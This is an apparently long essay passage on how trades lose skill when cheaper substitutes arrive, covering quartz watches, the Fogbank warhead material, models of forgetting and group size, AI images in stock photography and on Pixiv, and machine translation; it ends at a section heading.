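Watchmakers had long competed on accuracy, which anyone could measure. Swiss watches won the pocket-watch category every year from 1907 in the timekeeping contests at Kew, near London, and by 1945 Switzerland had more than 80 per cent of the world market, according to the magazine Works in Progress. In the 1970s a cheaper kind of watch began to keep better time than the Swiss ones.

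A mechanical watch keeps time with a small wheel that swings back and forth a few times a second. Temperature, position and the state of the oil all affect the wheel's rate. In a quartz watch, a battery makes a sliver of crystal vibrate 32,768 times a second, and a circuit halves that number fifteen times to get one pulse per second. A good mechanical watch gains or loses a few seconds a day, about as much as an ordinary quartz watch does in a week. Swiss engineers had a quartz prototype in 1962 (Raffaelli, 2013, *Mechanisms of Technology Re-Emergence and Identity Change in a Mature Field*), but the Swiss industry had little interest in retooling to mass-produce it. Japanese firms mass-produced quartz watches, and the price of quartz movements fell by a factor of 100.

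The first link in the chain, that the cheap product is worse, does not hold here by the trade's own main test. Buyers could see this for themselves by checking a watch against the time signal on the radio. Many watchmakers still disagreed. One who worked through the period told Raffaelli that colleagues thought quartz watches inferior and often refused to work on them because they were not "true watches". They may have been right about finish, but they had spent their careers on a skill that the new watches did not need, and experts' rankings are weaker evidence when their own trade is at stake.

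Swiss watchmaking employment fell from 89,000 in 1970 to 33,000 in 1985, and output fell from 96 million watches in 1974 to 45 million in 1983, according to Commoncog's *How Swatch Saved the Swiss Watch Industry, But Not From Quartz*. Quartz was only one cause. The historian Donzé notes that Japanese makers began expanding in the second half of the 1960s with good mass-produced mechanical watches and turned to quartz afterwards. Some Swiss jobs would probably have gone even without quartz.

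Mechanical watchmaking survived, and a cheap quartz watch helped to pay for its revival. The Swatch, launched in 1983, was a plastic fashion accessory that cost 80 per cent less to produce than a typical mechanical watch. According to Raffaelli, its success restored the industry's finances and confidence. From about 1990 Swiss firms invested in mechanical watches again, this time as luxuries. By 2008 they were making 4.3 million a year at an average export price of $2,612, compared with $211 for a Swiss quartz watch and $2 for a Chinese one. These mechanical watches made up about a sixth of Swiss output by number and more than 70 per cent by value, but fewer than one in 250 of the watches made worldwide.

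Raffaelli examined 700 Swiss watch advertisements in trade journals to trace how the makers' selling points changed. Before 1983, 44 per cent of them mentioned a mechanical movement and 43 per cent a quartz one. Only 8 per cent mentioned a mechanical movement in 1984, but by 2006 the figure was 78 per cent and none mentioned quartz. The share giving the firm's founding date rose from 5 per cent before 1983 to 28 per cent after 1990. The makers had stopped promoting accuracy and were promoting heritage and status instead. Veblen described a similar change in taste, in which diners came to prefer candles after better lighting became cheap. The new image and the recovery in sales came together, but the advertisement counts cannot establish how far one caused the other.

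Raffaelli's dissertation, *Identity and Institutional Change in a Mature Field* (2013), partly credits the survival of watchmaking skill through the lean years to "guardians" who preserved the values attached to the old technology while presenting them in a new way. The Swiss watchmaking region had long had training centres and shared professional standards. Collectors also helped, because old mechanical watches need regular servicing by someone who can take them apart. The American collectors' association runs a school of horology, where Raffaelli sat in on a course. This evidence doesn't show how many watchmakers the schools and collectors kept in work.

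The slump was also short. By 1996, twelve years after the low point, mechanical watches were back to 63 per cent of the advertisements, and a watchmaker who was 45 in 1984 had not yet reached retirement age. The Swiss could still ask older staff how the work was done, whereas the people reviving Dhaka muslin had to work from museum pieces.

### Fogbank

The American nuclear weapons programme could not do the same when it needed more Fogbank, a secret material in the W76, a submarine-launched warhead. The fullest public account is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. Y-12, a weapons plant in Tennessee, made Fogbank in the 1980s. Production ended in the 1990s, and the government dismantled the facilities except for a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began a programme to refurbish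 the W76. By then almost everyone who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left, and the agency had kept few records of the process.

NNSA knew this was one of the programme's highest risks. It planned to open a new plant early enough to allow two years of practice, and to experiment in the pilot plant in the meantime. It also considered an easier substitute in 2000 but dropped it, confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. In a review of an earlier warhead, NNSA had itself warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong. The Navy preferred Fogbank anyway, because it had a record in real nuclear tests and computer models could not yet show that a substitute would behave the same way.

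Work at the pilot plant stopped after 2003, when the money went to other weapons, and resumed in 2004 on a smaller scale than planned. The new plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for practice. It was the first manufacturing facility Y-12 had built in thirty years, so the site was also out of practice at construction. In May 2006 the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *W76 Life Extension Project* (2006) warned that the first refurbished warhead might miss its schedule and budget.

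In March 2007 NNSA found problems in the final batches of Fogbank. Its emergency effort, Code Blue, made the material a priority for the weapons laboratories and factories but missed the September 2007 deadline. The first refurbished warhead was finished a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, of which $22 million went on solving the production problems and $23 million on developing a substitute after all. The other $24 million kept the assembly plant in Texas on standby and maintained its technicians' skills while they had nothing to assemble.

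*Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a 2009 article from Los Alamos, one of the weapons laboratories, explains the cause. The new plant cleaned its raw material in a way that the old one had not, which removed a substance that used to leave a particular impurity in the finished Fogbank. Without that impurity, the material did not meet its requirements. *Curating the Stockpile*, by the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, sums this up as "It's the impurity, stupid!" The original makers seem not to have known that the impurity mattered. If so, calling them all back from retirement might not have solved the problem, because their success had depended on less pure raw material as well as on skill.

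The know-how was gone, but the specification and the tests had survived. They showed that the new batches were bad before anybody could say why, and later that the problem had been solved. Without them, the new staff might have approved the material, since a purer product sounds better. People who can no longer make a thing can still recognise a bad example if somebody has written down what a good one must do, and fixed tests may give evaluators of AI systems similar protection.

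NNSA denied losing the Fogbank recipe but admitted that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the work, in answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It described the new Fogbank as at least as good as the old. NNSA's account conflicts less with GAO's than it seems to, because a written recipe can survive after the practical knowledge needed to make it work is lost. GAO also blamed management for much of the delay, and pointed out that the plant opened late by almost exactly as long as the warhead was delayed. With the full two years for practice, the same loss of knowledge might have caused little trouble.

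### How fast experience fades

Airliner production provides a measure of how quickly a working factory loses what it has learned. Engineers had known since the 1930s that each doubling of the number of aircraft built cuts the labour needed for the next one by about 20 per cent. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, tested this rule on the 250 L-1011 TriStars that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. The rule worked well at first, and the 112th aircraft took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about a sixth as much as the first. After that the hours rose, when under the rule they should have kept falling.

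Benkard therefore let experience decay. In the simplest version of the model, the stock of experience *E* in any month is

*E*(this month) = δ*E*(last month) + aircraft built last month,

where δ is the fraction that survives from one month to the next. The traditional curve sets δ at 1. Letting it vary reduced the model's unexplained error (the sum of squared residuals) from 12.9 to 2.9. A fuller version also allowed for the fact that building one model of the TriStar was only partial practice for building another. It put δ at about 0.96. That sounds like slow decay, but 0.96 multiplied by itself twelve times is 0.61, so only 61 per cent of the experience at the start of a year is left at the end. Half is gone in about 17 months, and after five years 9 per cent remains.

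At that rate, the experience of a factory that builds the same number of aircraft every month levels off at 25 months' output, because the 4 per cent lost each month then equals the month's production. If the factory halves production for good, its stock of experience eventually halves too. Allowing for forgetting, Benkard estimated that doubling experience cuts labour by 35 to 40 per cent, so halving it would raise the hours per aircraft by 54 to 67 per cent. On these figures, a trade that shrinks to half its size and stays there becomes noticeably worse at its work.

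Hours probably rose more because workers left or changed jobs than because they forgot their skills. Output swung between 4 and 42 aircraft a year, and workers whom Lockheed laid off in a slump often did not return. Under the union contract, senior workers had first claim on vacancies and could displace juniors during layoffs, so one change could move as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn. Benkard found that neither a strike in 1977 nor idle staff kept on the payroll explained the rise in hours. The data cover hours and output but not individual workers, so they cannot separate what people forgot from what departing workers took with them.

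The 61 per cent figure comes from a single aircraft programme with unusual seniority rules, where production was so slow that workers rarely repeated some tasks. A freelance illustrator may forget at a different rate. The figure also measures labour rather than quality. Aircraft have to pass inspections however inexperienced the workforce is, so mistakes led to extra hours of correction. In a trade without inspections, the same loss of experience could lead to worse work at the same price.

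### How many people a skill needs

A trade can also lose skill because too few people practise it. The anthropologist Henrich (2004) expressed this idea as a formula in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. In his model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the best of *N* practitioners. Copying is imperfect, so a newcomer typically ends up worse than that practitioner by an amount α. Results vary, with β measuring the spread, and through luck or experiment a few newcomers surpass the person they copied.

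The model's outcome depends on two quantities. The best of *N* people is better than the average person by β ln *N*, on the bell-like curve that Henrich uses (a Gumbel distribution), so newcomers who copy the best start from a higher level than the old average. They then lose α − 0.577β on average through bad copying. Subtracting the loss from the head start gives the change in average skill per generation:

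change = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

Skill therefore declines with fewer than exp(α/β − 0.577) practitioners. If α/β is 7, the threshold is about 616 people. Average skill then rises by about 0.5β per generation with 1,000 practitioners and falls by about 0.7β with 300. Harder skills have a higher α/β, and each extra point on this ratio multiplies the threshold by 2.7. The threshold is about 83 people at a ratio of 5 and about 4,550 at a ratio of 9. A shrinking group should lose its most difficult skills first and may go on improving at the easy ones.

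Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, and fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had hundreds. Tasmanian stone tools had become somewhat finer, as the model predicts for simpler skills. Henrich estimated that 800 to 1,000 people could learn a given craft from one another.

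In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, Read (2006) replied that the Tasmanians' tools were sufficient for what they did. On this view, people gave up skills because they had changed how they got their food, not because they had run out of experts to copy. Henrich's answer to such arguments was that hunter-gatherers in the similar climate of Tierra del Fuego used bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. Read's doubt also applies to any craft that buyers abandon. The craft's disappearance doesn't prove that anybody lost the ability to keep it, because people may have sensibly decided that it was no longer worth years of practice.

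Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) made a broader attack in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They objected that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and that the link between population size and skill disappears if learners copy only a parent or whatever most people do. They also objected that the model treats a person's skill as fixed, whereas a group that has lost its gifted members can spend more time practising. This matters for modern trades, where fewer students could train for longer, provided somebody pays for it.

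Henrich, Boyd and colleagues defend the model in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, pointing out that the original article had already allowed for learning from parents. If newcomers copy the best practitioner only some of the time and their parents otherwise, skill changes more slowly but the threshold stays the same. They also cite laboratory experiments in which larger groups accumulated more skill. The field evidence is less favourable. *Expanding the causal menu* quotes a review in which more than two-thirds of tests failed to support the effect of population size. However, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, studied 40 farming and herding groups and found richer toolkits in the larger ones. Henrich and colleagues reply that many of the negative tests counted the local population when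 they should have counted everyone who exchanged knowledge.

Henrich did not measure α or β for any real skill, so the figure of 616 illustrates the formula and is not an estimate of how many translators or watchmakers the world needs. Manuals, recordings and good teaching should reduce α and with it the threshold. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of practitioners, losing a given number of them matters less in a large trade. If every Swiss watch worker had counted as a practitioner, the fall from 89,000 to 33,000 would have reduced the gain per generation by only about β, whereas a fall from 1,000 to 10 would reduce it by 4.6β.

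The model's most important assumption for the claim about lost judgement is that every newcomer can tell who the best practitioner is. Newcomers who cannot tell must pick somebody at random, which has the same effect as setting *N* to 1. If α/β is 7, average skill would then fall by 6.4β in a generation, even in a trade with thousands of excellent practitioners.

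## 2000 to 2026: stock photographs, from cheap licences to AI images

Newcomers who cannot judge skill can still copy whoever sells most. This is easy in stock photography because the websites record which pictures sell and tend to show popular ones first. Economists have used the same sales records to judge whether the pictures got better or worse once AI could make them.

### Slides, catalogues and one-dollar pictures

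Stock photographs are existing pictures that publishers and advertisers license because it costs less than commissioning new ones. *The Stock Photo Industry and Generative AI* (Wolff, 2025) traces the trade back to the 1920s. In the days of film, agencies kept slides, many left over from magazine assignments, in filing cabinets. Publishers employed photo researchers who knew which specialist library to try, borrowed the slides and returned them after printing. In the 1980s and 1990s agencies began sending out glossy catalogues, and some photographers hired models and worked only for stock. CD-ROMs and searchable websites followed, and buyers who could search by keyword had less need of a researcher.

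Agencies sold two main kinds of licence. The price of a rights-managed licence depends on how the buyer will use the picture, while a royalty-free licence allows repeated use for one fee. *Getty Historic Numbers 2002 Thru 2007* (Pickerell, 2008) reports that a rights-managed picture at Getty Images, the largest agency, cost about $550 on average between 2002 and 2007. The average royalty-free picture cost $107 in 2002 and $256 by early 2006.

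By then a Canadian website, iStockphoto, was selling pictures for about a dollar. Its founder, Bruce Livingstone, had started it around 2000 with 1,600 of his own images. According to Zuckerman (2009), in *Jeff Howe on crowdsourcing*, members at first earned a credit for each photo they uploaded and could spend it on three downloads. Livingstone then began charging 25 cents a picture. Sites that sold licences this cheaply became known as microstock, and Getty bought iStockphoto for $50 million in 2006. *Crowdsourcing Markets*, a business book, reports that soon afterwards ten credits cost $12 and each picture cost between one and fifteen credits. The most expensive download therefore cost $18, about a fourteenth of Getty's royalty-free average.

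Press coverage credited amateurs with making such prices possible. The journalist Jeff Howe said iStockphoto could undercut competitors by 99 per cent because amateurs were willing to upload their entire collections, according to Joho the Blog's *[berkman] Jeff Howe on crowd sourcing*. Surveys suggest the contributors were more skilled than the term "amateurs" implies. For *Moving the crowd at iStockphoto*, Brabham (2008) received survey replies from 651 contributors and found them a homogeneous and elite group, motivated most by making money, developing their skills and having fun. In a later review, *The myth of amateur crowds*, Brabham (2012) concluded that people who join crowdsourcing schemes are largely professionals and experts.

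People still had to inspect cheap pictures. In the speech *Monetizing The Crowd In A Web 2.0 World*, Livingstone (2006) advised other founders to have "human filters", either staff or members, rate and sort everything that came in, and predicted disaster for anyone who accepted submissions without them. iStockphoto's own editors chose which submissions to sell. *Crowdsourcing Markets* described the results as perhaps below Getty's standard but adequate for an office newsletter or even a magazine spread. That was one writer's impression, and there is little other evidence on the quality of early microstock.

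### Getty's sales and photographers' pay

Livingstone argued that iStockphoto had created customers who could never have bought from Getty, much like the club secretary who will pay 5 for a leaflet but not 100. The sales volumes make this plausible. He reported a download every three seconds, or about 10.5 million a year. Getty sold about 1.7 million pictures under its two main kinds of licence in 2006, based on figures in Selling Stock's *Getty Reports 2006 Results*. Getty also didn't lose sales at first. It licensed 355,000 pictures in the last quarter of 2004 and 419,000 in the same quarter of 2006, though it bought other agencies during that time.

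The older business began to shrink in 2007. Getty's revenue from rights-managed and single royalty-free pictures fell about 13 per cent, from $144.7 million in the first quarter of 2007 to an estimated $126.3 million a year later, according to Selling Stock's *Getty's Q1 Revs Rise 9.7%*. Getty's own results, reprinted in SHOOTonline's *Getty Images Reports Financial Results Fourth Quarter and 2007*, show that micropayment revenue grew significantly while revenue from traditional creative pictures fell. Some buyers had probably switched to micropayment pictures, but company totals cannot show how many. Prices at traditional agencies had not yet collapsed. Selling Stock's *Alamy Reports 2007 Results* found that average prices at Alamy, a rival agency, had been roughly stable since the start of 2006.

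Photographers lost income when a buyer switched from a traditional licence to a cheap download. Agencies usually pay the creator 15 to 40 per cent of each licence fee, according to *Is AI Art Another Industrial Revolution in the Making?* (2023). At 30 per cent, a photographer earns about $77 from a $256 licence and 36 cents from a $1.20 download, so it takes more than 200 downloads to replace one traditional sale.

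A typical photographer's income is hard to judge from agency totals, because the number of photographers changes too. Adobe (2024) announced that earnings at its agency, Adobe Stock, were at an all-time high, and gave growth in new contributors as one of the reasons. Total earnings can rise while the average contributor earns less. Notebookcheck's *AI-generated images found to make more money on Adobe Stock* reports that an image made without AI earned 3.75 cents a month, according to Stock Performer, a company that tracks contributors' sales. At that rate, a photographer with 2,000 such images would earn $75 a month. Stock work had therefore become a poor living for many people before AI images could have had much effect, and some of those who left after 2022 might have left anyway.

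### A marketplace admits AI images

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how AI affected the trade. It studies an unnamed marketplace with almost half a billion pictures and videos. In December 2022 the marketplace announced that it would accept AI images if sellers labelled them, but not images that featured real brands or illustrated the news, mainly because of copyright. AI images could therefore start to appear in searches for "tennis ball" but not for Starbucks.

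Goldberg and Lam collected 3.3 million images under 1,841 search terms and treated each term as a separate market. The 395 brand names, which were closed to AI, served as a control group. To separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed in 2023, such as advertisers' budgets, they used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the closed markets from the change in the markets open to AI.

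Suppose, with invented figures, that monthly uploads of tennis ball pictures rise from 40 to 88 while uploads of Starbucks pictures rise from 40 to 44. The open market grew by a factor of 2.2 and the closed one by a factor of 1.1. Dividing 2.2 by 1.1 gives 2, so AI doubled uploads. Goldberg and Lam worked with logarithms, which turn this division into a subtraction. The result is then 0.69, the logarithm of 2, which converts back to an increase of 100 per cent.

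Goldberg has since revised the results, and the newest figures are in *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026), the abstract of a talk given that May. The 2025 column in the table shows the earlier paper's figures, converted from logarithms to percentages.

| Effect of admitting AI images | Goldberg and Lam, May 2025 | Goldberg, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New images, all | +119% | +136% |
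| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Active sellers, all | +88% | +47% |
| Active sellers of non-AI images | −22% | −29% |
| Sales, all | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of non-AI images | −32% | −28% |
| Measured quality, all new images | +0.9% | +10% |
| Measured quality, non-AI images | +0.2% | +2% |

The 2025 paper's introduction gave different values for some of these figures. It put the rise in total sales at 39 per cent, which is the logarithmic estimate before conversion to a percentage change, and the fall in non-AI sellers at about 23 per cent. It also reported a gain in quality of about 2 per cent, although the detailed results show a rise of 0.45 on an average of 49.4, or about 0.9 per cent.

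Both versions find that AI images crowded out non-AI images while total sales grew. The size of that growth is less certain than its direction. The data recorded only whether an image had ever sold, so Goldberg and Lam assumed that every sale took place in the month of upload. When they spread the sales over later months, the estimated increase in total sales dropped from 48 to 13 per cent, but the estimated fall in non-AI sales stayed at about a third.

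The comparison also assumes that the closed markets, which serve as the control group, were unaffected. A photographer who switched from photographing tennis balls to branded coffee cups would raise production in the closed markets, which would exaggerate the crowd-out. Photographers who left the site altogether would lower production in both groups, so the comparison would miss some of the crowd-out. Goldberg and Lam also matched each open market with closed markets whose pictures looked very different, and still found more images overall and fewer made without AI.

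The platform's rules match those of Adobe Stock. According to Stock Performer (2023), Adobe Stock had accepted AI images since summer 2022 but began enforcing guidelines for them that December. If the study used Adobe Stock, some unlabelled AI images were already on sale during the "before" period, and the estimates would miss some of their effect.

### Who left

Goldberg and Lam attribute the improvement in non-AI images to weaker artists leaving first. The number of non-AI sellers fell, while the average quality score of their new pictures rose slightly. In *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025), an article from Stanford's business school, Goldberg said, "The good ones stay and the bad ones leave." This is the reverse of adverse selection, and labels telling buyers which images came from AI may help explain it.

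The average could also have risen because the same artists changed what they made. According to the 2026 abstract, non-AI producers moved into niches. Tracking individual artists would distinguish this explanation from departures, which would raise the average without improving any artist's score.

In their 2025 paper, Goldberg and Lam concluded that the sellers who left included some with a substantial share of sales, not only weak ones. They measured how concentrated sales were with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each seller's percentage share and adds up the results. Ten equal sellers score 1,000 and five score 2,000. Among non-AI images, the index rose by 539 from an average of 1,400, equivalent to going from about seven equal sellers to about five.

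Many sellers also stopped before AI images arrived in large numbers. During the six months the platform took to put its new policy into effect, the number of active non-AI sellers fell by about 16 per cent, compared with an eventual 22 per cent. They may have been anticipating the competition or objecting to the policy. One wrote on a contributors' forum, "how can we compete?"

Goldberg and Lam counted who uploaded non-AI images each month, so a photographer who switched to AI or moved to another site counts as a loss even if they still work in the trade. As evidence for the third link in the chain, that makers leave and train no successors, the 29 per cent fall is therefore closer to an upper limit on departures from this group than to a count of them.

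Production without AI fell less in markets for pictures of people, by about 17 per cent compared with 23 per cent elsewhere. The platform requires a signed release from anyone recognisable in a picture. A photographer can get one from a model, but an AI user may struggle to provide one for a face that happens to resemble someone real. Goldberg and Lam suggest that this rule gave photographers some protection.

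### Quality measured by sales

The quality score comes from a computer model that predicts whether an image will sell. Goldberg and Lam first used Google software to turn each picture into an embedding, a list of about a thousand numbers that represents its content and appearance. They then trained the model on the embeddings, sellers' keywords and sales records of images from before the policy change. Given one image that sold and one that did not, the model ranks the one that sold higher about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

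A high score therefore means that an image resembles those that sold before December 2022. The score is a reasonable measure of what buyers wanted, and the platform's own quality ranking moved in the same direction. But because it is based on buyers' choices rather than expert judgement, it cannot detect a decline in anything buyers overlook or separate adequate output from the best. If a publisher of school textbooks buys a handsome picture of a heart with the arteries in the wrong place, the sale counts in the picture's favour.

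The model also cannot learn from anything after 2022. An original picture that resembles no earlier bestseller may score badly, while an AI image that imitates one may score well. The embeddings could miss faults too. Google designed them to match pictures with search phrases, and a picture of a surgeon holding the wrong instrument still matches the word "surgeon". Goldberg and Lam argue that embeddings capture essentially everything consumers care about in an image. That may be true, but the embeddings could still miss faults that consumers don't care about.

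Measuring quality independently of sales would require people who know pictures and their subjects. Picture editors could score a random sample of images from both kinds of market, uploaded before and after the change, with dates, labels and sales figures removed. Specialists could separately count factual errors, such as the misplaced arteries. This count would be harder to bias than the scores, since editors may recognise AI images and mark them down for that. The same difference-in-differences comparison, applied to these results, would show whether the work had improved by these measures. It should cover the images people bought as well as those on offer, because poor pictures do little harm if nobody chooses them.

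The newest results also weaken the case for one benefit to buyers, greater variety. In 2025 Goldberg and Lam found that AI images added variety, but a year later Goldberg described AI production as heavily concentrated in the same kinds of image, which might limit its value. Buyers were still buying more, so they evidently wanted many of these pictures, but a site can sell more images while offering less choice than you would expect from the number of images it has.

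### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, used the same method on Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime- and manga-style art. Viewing is free, and artists earn money from subscriptions and commissions. In October 2022 an American company released NovelAI, an image generator that was unusually good at this style. By November about 22 per cent of new illustrations came from AI, but only 4 per cent of comics.

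Comics were harder for NovelAI to make because a character has to look the same in every panel. NovelAI started each picture from random noise, so the same instructions could produce different clothes or a different guitar each time. That hardly matters in a single illustration, so Kim and colleagues could compare about 675,000 illustrators with about 60,000 comic artists who were less exposed to AI. All of them had posted before the launch, and fewer than one in 200 went on to use AI for most of their work.

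Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1 per cent relative to those of comic artists, probably in part because their work was getting less attention. Users bookmark pictures they like, and after the launch each illustration collected roughly 30 per cent fewer new bookmarks relative to comics. Illustrators with links to commercial sites, who had the most to lose, cut their uploads by 14.3 per cent, compared with 9.4 per cent for the rest.

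Direct competition seems to have mattered too. Many Pixiv artists draw characters from a particular franchise, such as Pokémon, and AI users posted more images for some franchises than for others. Bookmarks fell further in franchises where AI images were more common. Uploads followed the same pattern, but so weakly that it could be chance. The most exposed illustrators began to avoid tags popular with AI users and to draw characters from more franchises, much as the stock photographers moved into niches.

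Illustrators who joined after the launch and worked mainly with AI posted about 15 pictures a month, while established illustrators posted between one and two. But each AI picture was slightly less popular on average, with 63 bookmarks a month in its first few months, compared with 75 for other illustrations.

The busiest 1 per cent of illustrators cut back most, by about 15 per cent, while the less active half posted about 7 per cent more. Kim and colleagues speculate that AI may have helped less experienced illustrators with sketches and details. They also point out that earlier studies, which found falls of 21 to 38 per cent, looked at popular or professionally selected artists and so would exaggerate the effect on artists in general. These findings are compatible with Goldberg and Lam's view that weaker artists left first, because an artist can be prolific without being good. But they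 mean that the lost work came largely from people who practised a great deal.

In the six months after the launch, about 109,000 new illustrators who worked mainly without AI joined, nearly five times the number of new AI users. The study does not estimate how many would have joined otherwise, but beginners were still arriving in March 2023, when its data end. Image generators have since become much better at repeating a character, so comic artists have probably lost some of their protection from AI competition. The estimates may be somewhat high if viewers who tired of AI illustrations turned to comics, since that would have raised the figures for the comparison group.

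### The agencies' rules

The large agencies took different positions on AI images. Adobe Stock accepts them if they are labelled. In May 2025 it had about 313 million AI images and 342 million others, according to PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025). Contributors had uploaded almost as many AI images in three years as other images in twenty, and the company had reportedly begun to limit submissions. These figures count images on offer, and most stock images never sell. Of the images Goldberg and Lam collected, 73 per cent had never sold.

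Early AI images sold well. Each earned about 17 cents a month on Adobe Stock, four and a half times as much as other images, according to Stock Performer data reported by Notebookcheck. Part of that lead must be due to age, because the AI images were all recent and stock pictures that sell usually do so within a few months of upload.

Getty Images and Shutterstock refused other people's AI images but offered AI generators of their own. In 2022 Shutterstock banned work from any generator except the one it was introducing with OpenAI, and it set up a fund to pay artists whose work had trained the software. Getty stopped accepting AI uploads in September 2022 and a year later launched a generator trained on its own library. In May 2023 Stock Performer found that Adobe was the only big agency still taking AI submissions. Wolff adds that agencies now license pictures and their descriptions for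 training AI, so a photographer's work can earn money by helping to build a competitor.

All three policies need people or software to check submissions. Goldberg and Lam quote a contributor to one marketplace who said that 85 to 90 per cent of the million files it added each week came from AI, and that it had hired "many, many moderators" to cope. These are a forum user's claims, but they suggest that cheap images can increase the demand for people to check them, at least for a time. However, moderators mainly look for technical faults, duplicates and legal problems, which is a narrower skill than choosing the best picture for a page.

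### AI music on Deezer

The French music streaming service Deezer reported in November 2025 that it was receiving about 50,000 wholly AI-generated tracks a day, 34 per cent of all new music. These tracks accounted for only about 0.5 per cent of listening, and Deezer judged that up to 70 per cent of those plays were fraudulent, generated by bots to collect royalties. Few listeners were therefore choosing AI music over human music, though not because they could hear the difference. In an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, commissioned by Deezer, 97 per cent failed to pick out the AI music among three tracks in a blind test. If passing meant classifying all three correctly, 87.5 per cent of people would fail by guessing, so listeners did worse than chance and must have shared some mistaken idea of how AI music sounds. They were asked to identify the AI music, not to judge which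 track was better, so the result doesn't show whether a trained musician would have ranked the human track first.

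## 2006 to 2021: machine translation and who could see its errors

The Deezer survey did not show what a trained musician would have heard. Translation researchers have made that kind of comparison several times, giving the same human and machine translations to professionals and to people without their training. The results matter because people who need a translation usually cannot read one of the two languages, so its accuracy is hidden from them.

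### Google Translate and translators' jobs

Babel Fish brought free translation to the web in 1997, and Google Translate followed in 2006. Google's first system was statistical. It split a sentence into short runs of words, found the most likely equivalent of each in a huge collection of human translations, and joined the results together. Often the pieces were right but the sentence as a whole was wrong. In 2016 Google began switching to a neural network, which converts the whole sentence into numbers and writes the translation word by word, taking into account the source and what it has already written. Neural translations read far more smoothly, but the systems of those years still handled each sentence separately, so they could give the same person or product a different name in the next sentence.

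Google released a phone app for Google Translate in 2010. *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) examined what happened to American translators afterwards. The app became available everywhere at once, which left no untouched region for comparison, so the study used differences in take-up, measured by interest in Google Translate across 695 local labour markets. Translators' employment did worse where interest was higher.

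App use and translators' jobs could be linked for other reasons. For instance, a town with a growing immigrant population may use the app more and also hire more interpreters, which would hide some of the damage. Economists address this with an instrumental variable, something that makes people use the app more but cannot affect translators' jobs in any other way. They count only the differences in use that the instrument explains. Llanos-Paredes and Frey report that an instrument supported the negative relationship, as did placebo regressions, which look for the same pattern where the app should have had no effect. It is always partly an assumption that an instrument affects the outcome in no other way, since no data can rule out every possibility.

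Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) reports that a slight rise in the use of machine translation went with a 0.71 per cent drop in the growth of translators' jobs. Frey estimates that employers would otherwise have created about 28,000 more jobs between 2010 and 2023, which is not a count of translators who left. According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, the number of American translators and interpreters climbed steeply until about 2010 and then barely grew, and their pay began to slip relative to the national average around then. A trade that stops growing needs fewer beginners even if nobody leaves, which matters for the third link in the chain.

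Employers also became less interested in language skills generally. In areas that used the app heavily, significantly fewer job advertisements asked for Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French or German, though the drop was smaller in IT and engineering. This could reduce firms' ability to judge translations as well as employment for people with language skills. A bilingual nurse or sales clerk is not paid to check translations but will notice a bad one, and a firm without such staff has to rely on outsiders.

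Other evidence on jobs is mixed. An OECD working paper, *Not lost in translation*, followed online vacancies for language professionals in ten countries from 2015 to 2019. Lightcast, which supplied the data, said in a 2023 press release, *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement*, that translation apps had not reduced the number of vacancies. But vacancies can hold steady and still be fewer than they would have been without the apps, and the period starts five years after the American slowdown. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution*, a study of a large online freelance marketplace, is closer to Frey's account. After Google switched to neural translation, sales of human translation fell, both in total and per translator.

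The tool was plainly worse than a translator when these effects began. Even in October 2017, with neural software, Google Translate's versions of Chinese news scored 54.1 out of 100 in a test where professional translations scored 68.5 (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*). The first two links therefore held, since the cheap product was worse and buyers took it anyway. Many of them must have known it was worse, because the early tool produced sentences that no person would write. Many others, like the club secretary, would never have paid a translator.

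### Microsoft's claim of parity

Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft tested whether the company's newest research system had caught up with human translators, and included Google's translations only for comparison. They hired bilingual crowd workers, who do small tasks online for pay, and showed them one Chinese sentence and one English version at a time, in random order. The workers moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. The researchers mixed in deliberately damaged translations to identify anyone who wasn't paying attention. The top-ranked Microsoft system averaged 69.0, half a point more than the professional translations.

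The team claimed human parity based on this result, defining parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores for machine and human translations. It added that the finding might not hold for other languages or kinds of text, and published its data so that others could check.

This definition makes parity easier to reach when the judges are inconsistent. Suppose, with invented figures, that judges score 1,000 human-translated sentences and 1,000 machine-translated ones, and the human translations lead by an average of 2 points. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20, the standard error of the lead is 0.89. The lead is 2.2 times its standard error, which is statistically significant. If less consistent judges raise the standard deviation to 30, the standard error rises to 1.34 and the same lead is only 1.5 times as large, which is not significant. The machine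 would then count as having reached parity, even though the translations are the same.

### Professionals judge the same translations

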